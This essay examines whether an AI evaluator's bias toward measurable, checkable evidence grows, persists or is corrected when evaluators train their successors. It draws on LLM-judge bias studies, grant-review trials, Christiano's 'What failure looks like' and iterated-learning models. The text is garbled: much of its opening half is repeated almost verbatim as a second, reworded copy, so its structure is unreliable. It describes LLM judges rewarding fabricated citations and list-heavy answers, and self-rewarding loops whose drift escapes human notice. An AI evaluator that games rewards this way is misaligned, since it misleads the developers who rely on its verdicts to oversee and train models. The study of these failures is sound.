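# Does a bias toward measurable evidence grow or shrink when AI evaluators train their successors?

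## What the loop is and what the bias is

An AI evaluator is a model, usually a large language model (LLM), that scores, ranks or criticises work. Because evaluators are cheap and fast, developers use them instead of human raters to compare finished systems and to provide the training signal for new ones. Suppose a research funder gives an evaluator two proposals. One lists forty milestones, such as datasets to release, experiments to run and error rates to reach by stated dates. The value of the other depends on a judgement about which questions in its field will matter in ten years. The evaluator can go through the milestones one by one, but nobody can yet tell whether the ten-year judgement is right. An evaluator that picks the milestones too often in equally good pairs like this one is biased toward measurable evidence. If developers then use its verdicts to train its successor, that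 bias may grow, persist or fade.

The Spanish funder La Caixa already does something close to this. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), it has LLMs score incoming proposals and sends the lowest scorers to two human experts for a quick look. A proposal that the model and both experts judge weak never gets a full review. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) tested LLM reviewers on six real computer science applications to EPSRC, the British public funder of engineering and physical science. They damaged the applications in known ways, such as inflating a budget or deleting its justification, and recorded which faults the reviewers caught. Human assessors found the LLM feedback largely valid but "skewed toward compliance checking over holistic assessment". That is roughly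 the bias in the example, though the study used only six proposals and a small model that runs on a single graphics card.

### How one evaluator produces the next

The loop has four steps. First, the evaluator reads pairs of proposals and picks one from each pair, or gives each proposal a score. Second, developers collect these judgements into a dataset. Third, they train a model on the dataset. Fourth, the trained model replaces the old evaluator. One pass through the four steps is a round.

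In a common version of the training step, the model learns to give each piece of work a numerical score W. The probability that it prefers A to B depends on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(W(A) − W(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap of zero into 50 per cent and a large positive gap into nearly 100 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the collected ones, whether the judgements behind them were sound or skewed. If the old evaluator picked the milestones slightly too often, the dataset contains that excess, and the new evaluator learns from it too.

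These loops come in three families. In amplification-style loops, the evaluator consults copies of the current model on parts of a hard question, and training teaches the next model to reach the same verdict without that help. In self-rewarding loops, a model scores its own outputs and learns from those scores in each round. In criteria-rewriting loops, the model revises the rubric, or written list of criteria, that it will apply in the next round. In one experiment in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), such a loop could not detect that its standard was wrong.

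### A test for measurability bias

Legible evidence is evidence that a judge can check quickly and state explicitly, such as a count, a citation, a passed test or a listed item. Measurability bias means giving such evidence more weight than its bearing on quality warrants. To measure the bias, an experimenter can build many pairs of proposals that are equal in real quality and differ only in how checkable their merits are, then record how often the evaluator picks the more checkable one. The experimenter shows each pair in both orders, because LLM judges often favour whichever answer comes first or last. An unbiased evaluator picks the more checkable proposal 50 per cent of the time, and one that picks it 56 per cent of the time has a bias of six percentage points. In the score formula above, a constant bonus of 0.24 for legibility would produce a bias of that size.

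The closest test to this one in the literature is in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length, list formatting or jargon, and then rewrite it back, so that both versions in each pair were model rewrites. Across their evaluators, the version formatted as a list won 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent. They also asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority verdict with the models' choices. For list formatting, the trained reward models departed from the human majority in only about 15 per cent of cases. People mostly preferred the lists too, perhaps with good reason, so a win rate far above 50 per cent need not be an error. The distance from 50 counts as bias only if the two versions are equally good.

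For research proposals that condition is hard to meet. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) compared LLM scores with expert scores on 2,267 British grant applications in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*. They stress that no gold standard for proposal quality exists. The original reviewers' scores correlated with one another at only 0.24 on average. Later results do not settle how good a proposal was either, because a sensible project can fail through bad luck.

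In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) offered 1,000 participants a choice between an expensive, highly rated hotel and a cheap, lower-rated one. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols; the other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. The expensive hotel won 51.6 per cent of choices when the ratings were numeric and 33.0 per cent when the prices were. The hotels were the same in both conditions, so the format biased people's choices, whichever hotel is better. Averaged over the two conditions, participants chose the hotel that was stronger on the numeric attribute 59.3 per cent of the time. The effect appeared in 20 of the 21 experiments, which had over 23,000 participants between them. The remaining experiment was designed to rule out the rival explanation that people take a number as a hint that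 the attribute matters. Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to the ease of comparing numbers.

The same swap would work on an evaluator choosing between two proposals, one stronger on near-term delivery and the other on long-term importance. One version presents the evidence on delivery as figures and the evidence on importance as prose, and the other version reverses the formats. An evaluator without the bias picks the proposal stronger on delivery equally often in both versions.

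The hotel result also casts doubt on using human choices as the standard. If people overweight numbers, an evaluator that agrees perfectly with them has the same bias, but a test that counts only departures from human judgement will measure that bias as zero.

### Error, length and style

Random error is different from bias. A careless evaluator often picks the wrong proposal, but across matched pairs its mistakes favour each side about equally, so its average stays near 50 per cent. With 400 independent pairs, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a result of 56 per cent. Thelwall and colleagues averaged up to ten scores per proposal, from differently worded prompts, because single scores are noisy. Averaging reduces that noise but doesn't remove a bias shared by all the scores.

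Length is harder to separate from legibility, because listing forty milestones makes a proposal longer. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, measures length bias as the judge's preference for the longer answer minus the human preference for it. To limit length differences before testing for other biases, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) requires the rejected answer in each pair to be at most twice as long as the chosen one. Length is still a poor substitute for legibility, since padding adds nothing to check and a single line stating a target error rate adds a good deal.

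Evaluators may also favour work in their own style. *PRIMEAPE* measures this as a judge's preference for a related model's answers beyond what the human labels support, minus the same excess in six control judges. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and related model. *LLM-REVal* (2025) gives a small example from research review, using 15 pairs of papers with matching keywords, chosen because LLM reviewers scored the LLM-written paper far higher. Human annotators preferred the human-written paper 56.7 per cent of the time and the LLM-written one 33.3 per cent. A model's preference for its own style will look just like measurability bias if the model tends to write in lists and figures, but will counteract that bias if it writes flowing prose. An experiment that tracks style through a training loop therefore shows whether some preference can grow, but not whether measurability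 bias does.

Two other known biases bear more directly on legibility, but they conflict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists faults of LLM judges, including authority bias, a preference for answers with citations even when the citations are fabricated. This is close to the bias in question, because answers earn credit for appearing to offer checkable evidence even when they offer none. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that evaluators also favour vague answers, which make many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones, and that reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs involving such answers. A simple preference for checkable claims would lead evaluators to favour the specific answers instead. Perhaps evaluators reward answers that appear to cover a lot, whether they contain a long list of milestones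 or a long list of platitudes.

Studies of LLM paper reviews add some weaker evidence. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) found that LLM reviewers focused mostly on technical validity and significantly overlooked novelty when naming weaknesses, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that human reviewers criticise novelty more heavily than LLMs do. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) examined 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and found that LLMs complained more often about missing comparisons with baselines, which a reviewer can verify by looking. But human reviewers complained more often about computing costs, which are also countable. These results show where reviewers direct their attention, but none comes from a matched-pair comparison, and *Beyond Imitation* suggests that the humans may not have had time to check technical details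 exhaustively.

### When relying on checkable evidence is no bias

Milestones are often a good sign. A team that can say what it will deliver by March has probably thought about the work, and the funder can check whether it delivered. If proposals with milestones succeed more often, an evaluator that favours them to just that degree is judging them accurately. Some evidence suggests that LLM reviewers pick up signals that predict success. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found that LLM reviews correlated only weakly with human reviews (below 0.16) but tracked certain later outcomes of the papers, such as citations, better than the human reviews did. The paper also warns that citation counts may reward incremental work in busy fields, so the LLMs and the outcome measure could share a bias.

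Ordinary caution can also skew an evaluator's choices. An evaluator that can verify one proposal's merits but has only weak evidence about the other's should rate the uncertain one closer to the average for its field. This makes the checkable proposal look better by comparison when both are excellent, and worse when both are poor. The test therefore needs equal numbers of strong and weak pairs. The effects of caution then roughly cancel out, while a measurability bias favours the checkable proposal in both kinds of pair.

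### Christiano's argument and its critics

The worry that AI in particular will favour what is easy to measure owes much to *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. Christiano observes that trial and error is a powerful way to reach any goal that gives quick, measurable feedback. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice gets no such feedback. Machine learning is trial and error on a vast scale, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal. He expects people to respond by building proxies for what they care about, such as reported crime for actual crime, and repairing the proxies when they fail.

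The next step in Christiano's argument matters most for a loop of evaluators. He expects the repair work to become too complex for human reasoning and to require trial and error too, at which point the repairs will also be aimed at "some easily measured objective". In the example of the two proposals, the funder notices the excess of milestones and trains a second evaluator to catch it, but chooses that evaluator by its score on a checkable benchmark.

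Tobias Baumann objected in the essay's comments that people and organisations have always pursued what they can measure, and that difficulty with other goals is a limitation of present methods that a more general intelligence need not share. Christiano largely conceded the second point, agreeing that AI need not have a comparative advantage at easily measured goals, and said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. Jan Kulveit suggested that human values might be complex combinations of easily measured goals and models of the world, in which case proxies could represent them.

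Carl Shulman objected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, so half-broken arrangements would not last. A commenter named SoerenMind answered that such systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. SoerenMind added that the plan most plausibly works if the systems produce solutions people can check, but in that case supervision would have been fairly easy anyway. I think this is the crux for evaluators too, because a successor can remove its predecessor's bias only if the process includes some way to detect that the bias is an error.

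## What the loop is and what the bias is

An AI evaluator is a model, usually a large language model (LLM), that scores, ranks or criticises work. Developers use evaluators instead of human raters, both to compare finished systems and to train new ones, because they are cheaper and faster. Suppose a research funder gives an evaluator two proposals. One lists forty milestones for releasing datasets, running experiments and reaching error rates by stated dates. The other's value depends on a judgement about which questions in its field will matter in ten years. The evaluator can go through the milestones line by line, but nobody can yet settle whether the judgement is right. An evaluator that usually picks the milestones when two such proposals are equally good has a bias toward measurable evidence. If developers then use its verdicts to train its successor, that bias may grow, persist or fade.

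Funders already do something close to this. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes how the Spanish funder La Caixa uses LLMs to score proposals, then has human experts briefly check the lowest-scoring ones. If two experts agree that a proposal is weak, it never gets a full review. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) tested LLM reviewers on six real applications to EPSRC, the British public funder of engineering and physical science. They damaged the applications in known ways, such as inflating a budget or deleting its justification, and recorded which faults the reviewers caught. Human assessors found the LLM feedback largely valid but "skewed toward compliance checking over holistic assessment". This is roughly the bias in the example, though the study used six computer science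 proposals and a small model that runs on a single graphics card.

### How one evaluator produces the next

The loop has four steps. The evaluator reads pairs of proposals and picks one from each pair, or gives each proposal a score. Developers collect these judgements into a dataset. They train a model on it. The trained model then replaces the old evaluator, and the cycle starts again. One pass through the four steps is a round.

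In a common version of the training step, the model learns to give each piece of work a numerical score W. The probability that it prefers A to B depends on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(W(A) − W(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap of zero into 50 per cent and a large positive gap into nearly 100 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the collected ones, and it fits sound and skewed judgements alike. If the old evaluator picked the milestones slightly too often, the dataset contains that excess and the new evaluator learns from it.

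These loops come in three families. In amplification-style loops, the evaluator consults copies of the current model on parts of a hard question, and training teaches the next model to reach the same verdict without that help. In self-rewarding loops, a model scores its own outputs and learns from those scores each round. In criteria-rewriting loops, the model revises the rubric, the written list of criteria it will apply in the next round. In one experiment in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), such a loop had no way to detect that its standard was wrong.

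### A test for measurability bias

Legible evidence is evidence that a judge can check quickly and state explicitly, such as a count, a citation, a passed test or a listed item. Measurability bias means giving such evidence more weight than its bearing on quality warrants. To measure it, a researcher can show an evaluator many pairs of proposals that are equal in quality and differ only in how checkable their merits are, and record how often it picks the more checkable one. Each pair should appear in both orders, because LLM judges often favour whichever answer comes first or last. The bias is the amount by which the rate exceeds 50 per cent, so an evaluator that picks the more checkable proposal 56 per cent of the time has a bias of six percentage points. In the score formula above, a constant bonus of 0.24 for legibility would produce that rate.

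The closest published test to this one is in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length, list formatting or jargon, and then rewrite it back, so that both versions in each pair were model rewrites. Across their evaluators, the version formatted as a list won 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent. They also had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority verdict with the models' choices. For list formatting, the trained reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15 per cent of cases. People mostly preferred the lists too, perhaps with good reason, so a win rate far above 50 per cent is not necessarily an error. The distance from 50 measures bias only if the two versions are equally good.

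That condition is hard to meet for research proposals. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) compared LLM scores with expert scores on 2,267 British grant applications in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, and they stress that there is no gold standard for proposal quality. The original reviewers' scores correlated with one another at only 0.24 on average. Later results are not conclusive evidence of a proposal's quality either, since a sensible project can fail through bad luck.

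An experiment on people avoids this difficulty. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 participants to choose between an expensive, highly rated hotel and a cheaper, lower-rated one. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, while the other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. The expensive hotel won 51.6 per cent of choices when the ratings were numeric and 33.0 per cent when the prices were. The hotels were the same in both conditions, so the difference shows a bias whichever hotel is better. Averaged over the two conditions, participants chose the hotel that was stronger on the numeric attribute 59.3 per cent of the time. The effect appeared in 20 of the 21 experiments, which had over 23,000 participants in total. The other experiment was designed to rule out the rival explanation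 that people take a number as a hint that the attribute matters. Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to numbers being easier to compare.

The same swap would work as a test of an evaluator. The evaluator would choose between two proposals, the first stronger on near-term delivery and the second on long-term importance. One version would give the evidence on delivery as figures and the evidence on importance as prose, and the other would reverse the formats. An evaluator without the bias would pick the first proposal equally often in both versions.

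The hotel result also makes human choices a doubtful standard for measuring bias. If people overweight numbers, an evaluator that agrees perfectly with them has the same bias, but a test that counts only its departures from human judgement will not detect it.

### Error, length and style

Random error differs from bias. A careless evaluator often picks the wrong proposal, but on matched pairs its mistakes fall on both sides, so its average stays near 50 per cent. With 400 independent pairs, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a result of 56 per cent would be unlikely to be due to chance. Thelwall and colleagues averaged up to ten scores per proposal, from differently worded prompts, because single scores are noisy. Averaging reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that all the scores share.

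Length is harder to separate, because listing forty milestones makes a proposal longer. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, measures length bias as the judge's preference for the longer answer minus the human preference for it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) limits the rejected answer to at most twice the length of the chosen one before testing for other biases. Length is still a poor substitute for legibility, because padding adds nothing to check, while a single line stating a target error rate adds a good deal.

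Evaluators may also favour work in their own style. *PRIMEAPE* measures how much more a judge favours a related model's answers than the human labels do, then subtracts the same excess in six control judges. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and related model. *LLM-REVal* (2025) has a small example from research review. It used 15 pairs of papers with matching keywords, picked because LLM reviewers scored the LLM-written paper far higher. Human annotators preferred the human-written paper 56.7 per cent of the time and the LLM-written one 33.3 per cent. A model's preference for its own style will look just like measurability bias if the model tends to write in lists and figures, but will counteract that bias if it writes flowing prose. An experiment that tracks style through a training loop therefore shows whether some preference can grow, but not whether measurability bias does.

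Two other known biases bear more directly on legibility, and they point in opposite directions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists authority bias as a fault of LLM judges, meaning that they prefer answers with citations, even fabricated ones. This resembles the bias toward measurable evidence, because an answer can earn credit for looking checkable when nothing supports it. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that evaluators also favour answers that make many vague claims over those that make a few specific ones, and that reward models differed from the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested this. A simple preference for checkable claims would favour the specific answers. Perhaps evaluators reward answers that appear to cover a lot, whether they list milestones or platitudes.

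Studies of LLM paper reviews add some weaker evidence. In *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025), LLM reviewers focused mostly on technical validity and significantly overlooked novelty when naming weaknesses. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also reports that human reviewers criticise novelty more heavily than LLMs do. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) examined 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and found that LLMs complained more often about missing comparisons with baselines, which a reviewer can easily verify. But human reviewers complained more often about computing costs, which are just as measurable. None of these are matched-pair results. They show what reviewers focus on, and *Beyond Imitation* suggests that the humans may not have had time to check technical details exhaustively.

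### When relying on checkable evidence is no bias

Milestones in a proposal are often a good sign. A team that can say what it will deliver by March has probably thought about the work, and the funder can hold the team to that commitment. If proposals with milestones succeed more often, an evaluator that favours them to just that degree is judging them correctly. LLM reviewers may pick up some such signals. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found that LLM reviews correlated only weakly with human reviews (below 0.16) but tracked certain outcomes after publication better than the human reviews did. The paper also warns that citation-based measures may reward incremental work in busy fields, so the LLMs and those measures could share a bias.

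Ordinary caution can also skew an evaluator's choices. An evaluator that can verify one proposal's merits but has only weak evidence about the other's should rate the uncertain one closer to the average for its field. This makes the checkable proposal look better than the other when both are excellent, and worse when both are poor. The test therefore needs equal numbers of strong and weak pairs, so that the effects of caution roughly cancel. A measurability bias favors the checkable proposal in both kinds of pair.

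### Christiano's argument and its critics

The worry that AI in particular will favour what is easy to measure owes much to *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. Christiano observes that trial and error is a powerful way to reach any goal that gives quick, measurable feedback. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice offers no such feedback. Machine learning is trial and error on a vast scale, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal. Christiano expects people to respond by building proxies for what they care about, such as reported crime for actual crime, and repairing the proxies when they fail.

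Christiano next expects the repair work itself to become too hard for human reasoning and to need its own trial and error, at which point the repairs also pursue "some easily measured objective". This step matters most for a loop of evaluators. In the example of the two proposals, the funder would notice the excess of milestones and train a second evaluator to catch it, but would select that evaluator by its score on some checkable benchmark.

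In the comments on the essay, Tobias Baumann objected that people and organisations have always pursued what they can measure. He also argued that AI's difficulty with other goals is a limitation of present methods, which a more general intelligence need not share. Christiano largely conceded the second point, agreeing that AI need not have a comparative advantage at easily measured goals, but said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. Jan Kulveit suggested that human values might themselves be complex combinations of easily measured goals and models of the world, in which case proxies could represent them.

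Carl Shulman objected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, so the half-broken arrangements in the essay would not last. The commenter SoerenMind answered that such systems might aim at the wrong thing when people used them for alignment work. The plan is most plausible if the systems produce solutions that people can check, and in that case supervision would have been fairly easy anyway. Evaluators face the same difficulty, because a successor can remove its predecessor's bias only if something in the process identifies the bias as an error.

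A separate post, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, argues that people try a new optimiser on everything and quickly notice where it fails. Its example is George Dantzig, who invented a practical method for linear optimisation in the late 1940s and used it to plan his own diet. The first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods and got 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after a few more attempts he went back to common sense. The post also asks why ease of measurement should matter more than other weaknesses of machine learning, such as its need for large datasets. One reader replied that Dantzig's program only made recommendations, which he could refuse, whereas a system with some autonomy can do unexpected things before anyone realises. Training loops are closer to the autonomous case, because an evaluator's verdicts can pass into its successor without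 a person reading most of them. A six-point tilt is also much harder to notice than 500 gallons of vinegar in a diet.

In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Sam Clarke (2020) argues that society could get stuck with bad proxies through competition, lobbying by those who profit, or honest doubt about whether things are getting worse. One of Clarke's examples is predictive policing that is biased against people of colour. Rohin Shah questioned this example, asking whether people would, on reflection, choose more crime with biased humans over less crime with a biased algorithm. Clarke agreed that the algorithm with the easily measured goal is sometimes the right choice, but added that each such choice may entrench the use of such algorithms. Neither Clarke nor the essay's critics offer a measurement, so the argument is a reason to look for the bias but doesn't show how large it is.

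### Accumulation, compounding and correction

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a department that maximises its publication count. At first the research improves, but later the staff flood journals with variations of the same paper. Neth also gives a simple model in which two goods, x and y, have a true value of x + y, and limited resources force a trade-off between them (2^x + 2^y can be at most 20). The best feasible point is about 3.32 of each. Maximising a proxy that counts only x drives y to zero and gives a total of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each. So whether maximising a proxy does harm depends on conditions that include the starting point and how far the neglected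 good can fall.

Goodhart's law can operate in a loop whose evaluator never changes, because it requires only a fixed measure and enough pressure to optimize for it. Suppose the evaluator has a constant bias of six points. A model that writes proposals learns from the evaluator's verdicts round after round, and its proposals include more and more milestones. This is accumulation, in which the outputs tilt further toward measurable evidence while the evaluator's bias stays the same.

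Compounding means that the evaluator's own bias grows each round, say from six points to nine to fourteen, because each evaluator learns from its predecessor's skewed verdicts and ends up more skewed than its predecessor. Correction means that the evaluator's bias shrinks, say from six points to three to one.

The number of milestones in the proposals rises under both accumulation and compounding, so an experimenter can't use it to distinguish them. It can even rise during correction, because an evaluator whose bias has dropped to three points still rewards milestones more than it should. To distinguish the three cases, the experimenter has to test every round's evaluator on the same matched pairs instead of on proposals from the loop.

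## A simple model of how a bias changes from round to round

The same small bias can accumulate, compound or be corrected, and simple arithmetic shows how much the results differ. The two models below are illustrations with made-up numbers, not findings. In the first, the evaluator changes every round, while in the second only the AI model it judges changes.

### When each evaluator learns from the last

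Let b(t) be the evaluator's bias on the matched-pair test after t rounds, with five percentage points written as 0.05. The next evaluator's bias is

b(t+1) = a·b(t) + s

Here a is the share of the old bias that carries over after any correction, and s is the new bias that each round adds. Suppose the first evaluator has a bias of 0.05 and each round adds 0.01.

| Round | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
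|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

With a = 0.8, the bias stays at 0.05, because each round removes a fifth of it, or 0.01, and adds 0.01 back. With a = 1, the bias grows by one point a round. With a = 1.2, it grows faster every round and reaches about 0.57, which is impossible because the evaluator would have to pick the checkable proposal more than 100 per cent of the time. The formula is a fair approximation only while the bias is small. A more careful model would apply the formula to the score formula's legibility bonus, which has no ceiling, and the pick rate would then level off as it approached 100 per cent.

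When a is below 1, the bias settles where each round removes as much as it adds. Setting b(t+1) equal to b(t) gives a limit of s/(1 − a), which is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 in this example. The limit doesn't depend on the starting bias. An evaluator that began with a bias of 0.15 would be down to about 0.06 after ten rounds, and one that began with none would be up to about 0.045. Someone who saw only those ten rounds of growth from zero would probably call it compounding. So a loop that corrects a fifth of its bias every round can still settle at a lasting bias, even if the first evaluator had none. The limit rises steeply as a approaches 1. If each round removed a twentieth of the bias instead of a fifth, the limit would be 0.20.

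Plain copying of the old evaluator's verdicts should give an a of about 1. If unbiased people supplied a fifth of the labels, a would fall to about 0.8. An ordinary cleaning step can push a above 1, even though a copy has no obvious reason to be more biased than the original. For example, an evaluator might pick the milestones 56 per cent of the time, with each verdict drawn independently. If developers ask it five times about each pair to reduce noise and keep the majority verdict, that verdict favours the milestones 61 per cent of the time. The six-point bias becomes an eleven-point bias in the training data, so a is about 1.9.

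In practice, a probably isn't constant either. People may not notice a two-point bias for many rounds, but they intervene when the bias is twenty points. In that case, a stays near 1 while the bias is small and drops once the bias is large, so the bias climbs to roughly the level at which people start to notice it.

### When the judge never changes

The second model describes accumulation. Each round, the model that writes the answers trains on those that the judge selects:

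new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × reward)

The constant η sets how strongly each round of training responds to reward. If legible answers earn an extra reward Δ, each round multiplies their odds by exp(ηΔ). If ηΔ = 0.2, their odds rise by about 22 per cent a round. Legible answers that start with a 20 per cent share, or odds of 1 to 4, then reach odds of about 1.85 to 1 after ten rounds, which is a share of about 65 per cent. If the judge is equally biased but every round restarts from the original model, the increase applies only once, and the share stays at about 23 per cent however many rounds the developers run.

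Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derived this rule from a simple picture of how people filter AI output. A model generates several candidates, a person picks one and is more likely to pick those with higher reward, and the next model is trained on the picks. With a very large number of candidates, this gives the rule above with η = 1. The rule has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered this form.

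Ferbach and colleagues also connect the loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. They show that t rounds of selection have the same effect as a single training run with a penalty weight of 1/t. Ten rounds, each making a small change, are therefore equivalent to one run with a tenth of the penalty weight. A developer who inspects each round separately will see only the small changes and may miss their combined effect.

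The bias grows more slowly when the judge has fewer candidates to choose from. If it chooses between only two answers at a time, the same reward advantage of 0.2 raises the legible share from 20 to about 40 per cent in ten rounds. Every answer in the example still eventually becomes legible, though. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model trained repeatedly on only its own selected outputs ends up producing only the highest-scoring kind of output that the initial model could produce.

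In many real loops, the judge and the outputs change together. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add a step to this kind of selection in which users' preferences move partway toward the features of the model's current outputs after each round. They model human users, but an evaluator that trains on its own loop's outputs is in much the same position. Without outside data, any single kind of output can take over, and an early advantage in both the outputs and the preferences is enough to make its dominance permanent. If developers mix in enough fixed reference data, the system settles at the same point wherever it starts.

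The proof's worst-case bound guarantees this only if selected outputs make up less than about a sixth of the training data, or a much smaller share if users choose sharply. Real loops may need far less reference data than this bound requires. In the example with an unchanging judge, drawing half of each round's data from the original model would hold the legible share at about 24 per cent.

### Why chains of learners drift toward a shared prior

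Neither model explains where the new bias s comes from. Research on how languages change suggests one possible source. In iterated learning, each learner infers a rule from examples that the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) assumes that all learners start with the same prior, meaning the same initial weighting of the possible rules, and update it by Bayes' theorem. The prior covers anything that makes a rule easier to adopt, including memory limits and the quirks of a learning algorithm, so it need not be a belief.

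Suppose each learner picks a rule at random, choosing each rule with the probability the learner gives it after seeing the examples. Griffiths and Kalish prove that, along the chain of learners, the chance of picking a rule approaches that rule's prior probability, whatever the first learner saw. This happens because every learner applies the prior again, while the influence of the first examples fades.

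Their two-language case has the same form as the formula for b(t). Suppose an evaluator either has the habit of favouring checkable evidence or lacks it. If it lacks the habit, its successor acquires it 30 per cent of the time. If it has the habit, its successor loses it 10 per cent of the time. The probability x that the current evaluator has the habit then follows x(t+1) = 0.6·x(t) + 0.3, and it settles at 0.75 even if the first evaluator was unbiased. In a chain like this, a is 1 minus the two probabilities of switching, so it can't exceed 1 and the bias can't grow without limit.

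Learners that always adopt the most probable rule can adopt the habit more often than its prior probability. Suppose the prior gives the habit a probability of 60 per cent, and each learner sees just one verdict, which reflects its predecessor's rule 55 per cent of the time. Evidence that weak never outweighs the prior, so every learner adopts the habit. Learners that chose each rule at random, in proportion to its probability, would adopt the habit 60 per cent of the time in the long run. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, argue that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases in this way. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* points out that, if they are right, the strength of a pattern across languages may be unrelated to the strength of the bias that produced it. Similarly, if evaluators strongly preferred milestones after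 many rounds, that wouldn't show that the base model had a strong preference too.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. In their account, each model passes the next a set of questions with answers or, for evaluators, pairs of proposals with verdicts. The data follow a rule that nobody needs to state, such as how concise an answer should be. Each new model starts from the shared prior, reads its predecessor's examples, settles on the most probable rule and generates new examples from it. The proof treats the chain as a version of expectation-maximisation, a statistical algorithm that improves an estimate step by step. After enough rounds, the models put nearly all their confidence in one rule, a peak of the shared prior. It can be a local peak, so the starting point may still matter.

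Large datasets slow this down. The more examples each model trains on, the less the prior affects the result of any one round and the closer the model stays to its predecessor. If an evaluator trains on tens of thousands of verdicts, its bias might barely change in the three or four rounds that a developer runs.

The result also depends on models adopting the most probable rule, since a chain of models that chose rules at random would only reproduce the prior. Ren and colleagues argue that a language model effectively adopts the most probable rule when it learns from examples in its prompt. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) sets out a method for testing whether a model chooses randomly or deterministically.

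### What happened in the language-model chains

Ren and colleagues first used a puzzle in which some objects turn on a light. Each of five objects could be "on", "off" or "undetermined", which gives 243 possible rules. A model saw a few examples, guessed the rule and wrote new examples. The next copy saw only those new examples. Over successive rounds, the models' uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero.

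They then introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding a hint to the instructions about turning off the screen after the experiment. The correct rule left the screen undetermined, but the chains drifted toward "off". When the examples gave only weak evidence for the correct rule, five of the six versions of the hint led to near certainty in "off". Stronger evidence limited the bias, as the theory predicts.

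The next test added a check between rounds. The chains began from eight examples that fitted two rules equally well, and one of those rules had the screen off. In one condition, an external program tested each proposed rule against the examples and reported the failures. With the newer of two GPT-3.5 versions, this raised the average fit of the final rule from 5.6 examples to 7.4, and the share of chains that ended with the screen off from 80 to 100 per cent. With Claude 3 Haiku, the fit rose from 6.4 to 7.5 and the share stayed at 90 per cent. Ren and colleagues treated the planted bias as desirable here, so they counted this as a success. It is a bad result for someone who wants to remove a bias, because the program checked only whether a rule fitted the examples, and the biased rule fitted them all.

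When the models checked their own rules, the share with the screen off fell from 70 to 40 per cent for the older GPT-3.5 and from 90 to 60 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku, but rose from 80 to 95 per cent for the newer GPT-3.5.

This fits the theory, in which a filter rules out some hypotheses and the chain then moves toward whichever remaining one the prior favours most. So a filter can stop a drift only if it tests for the trait that is drifting.

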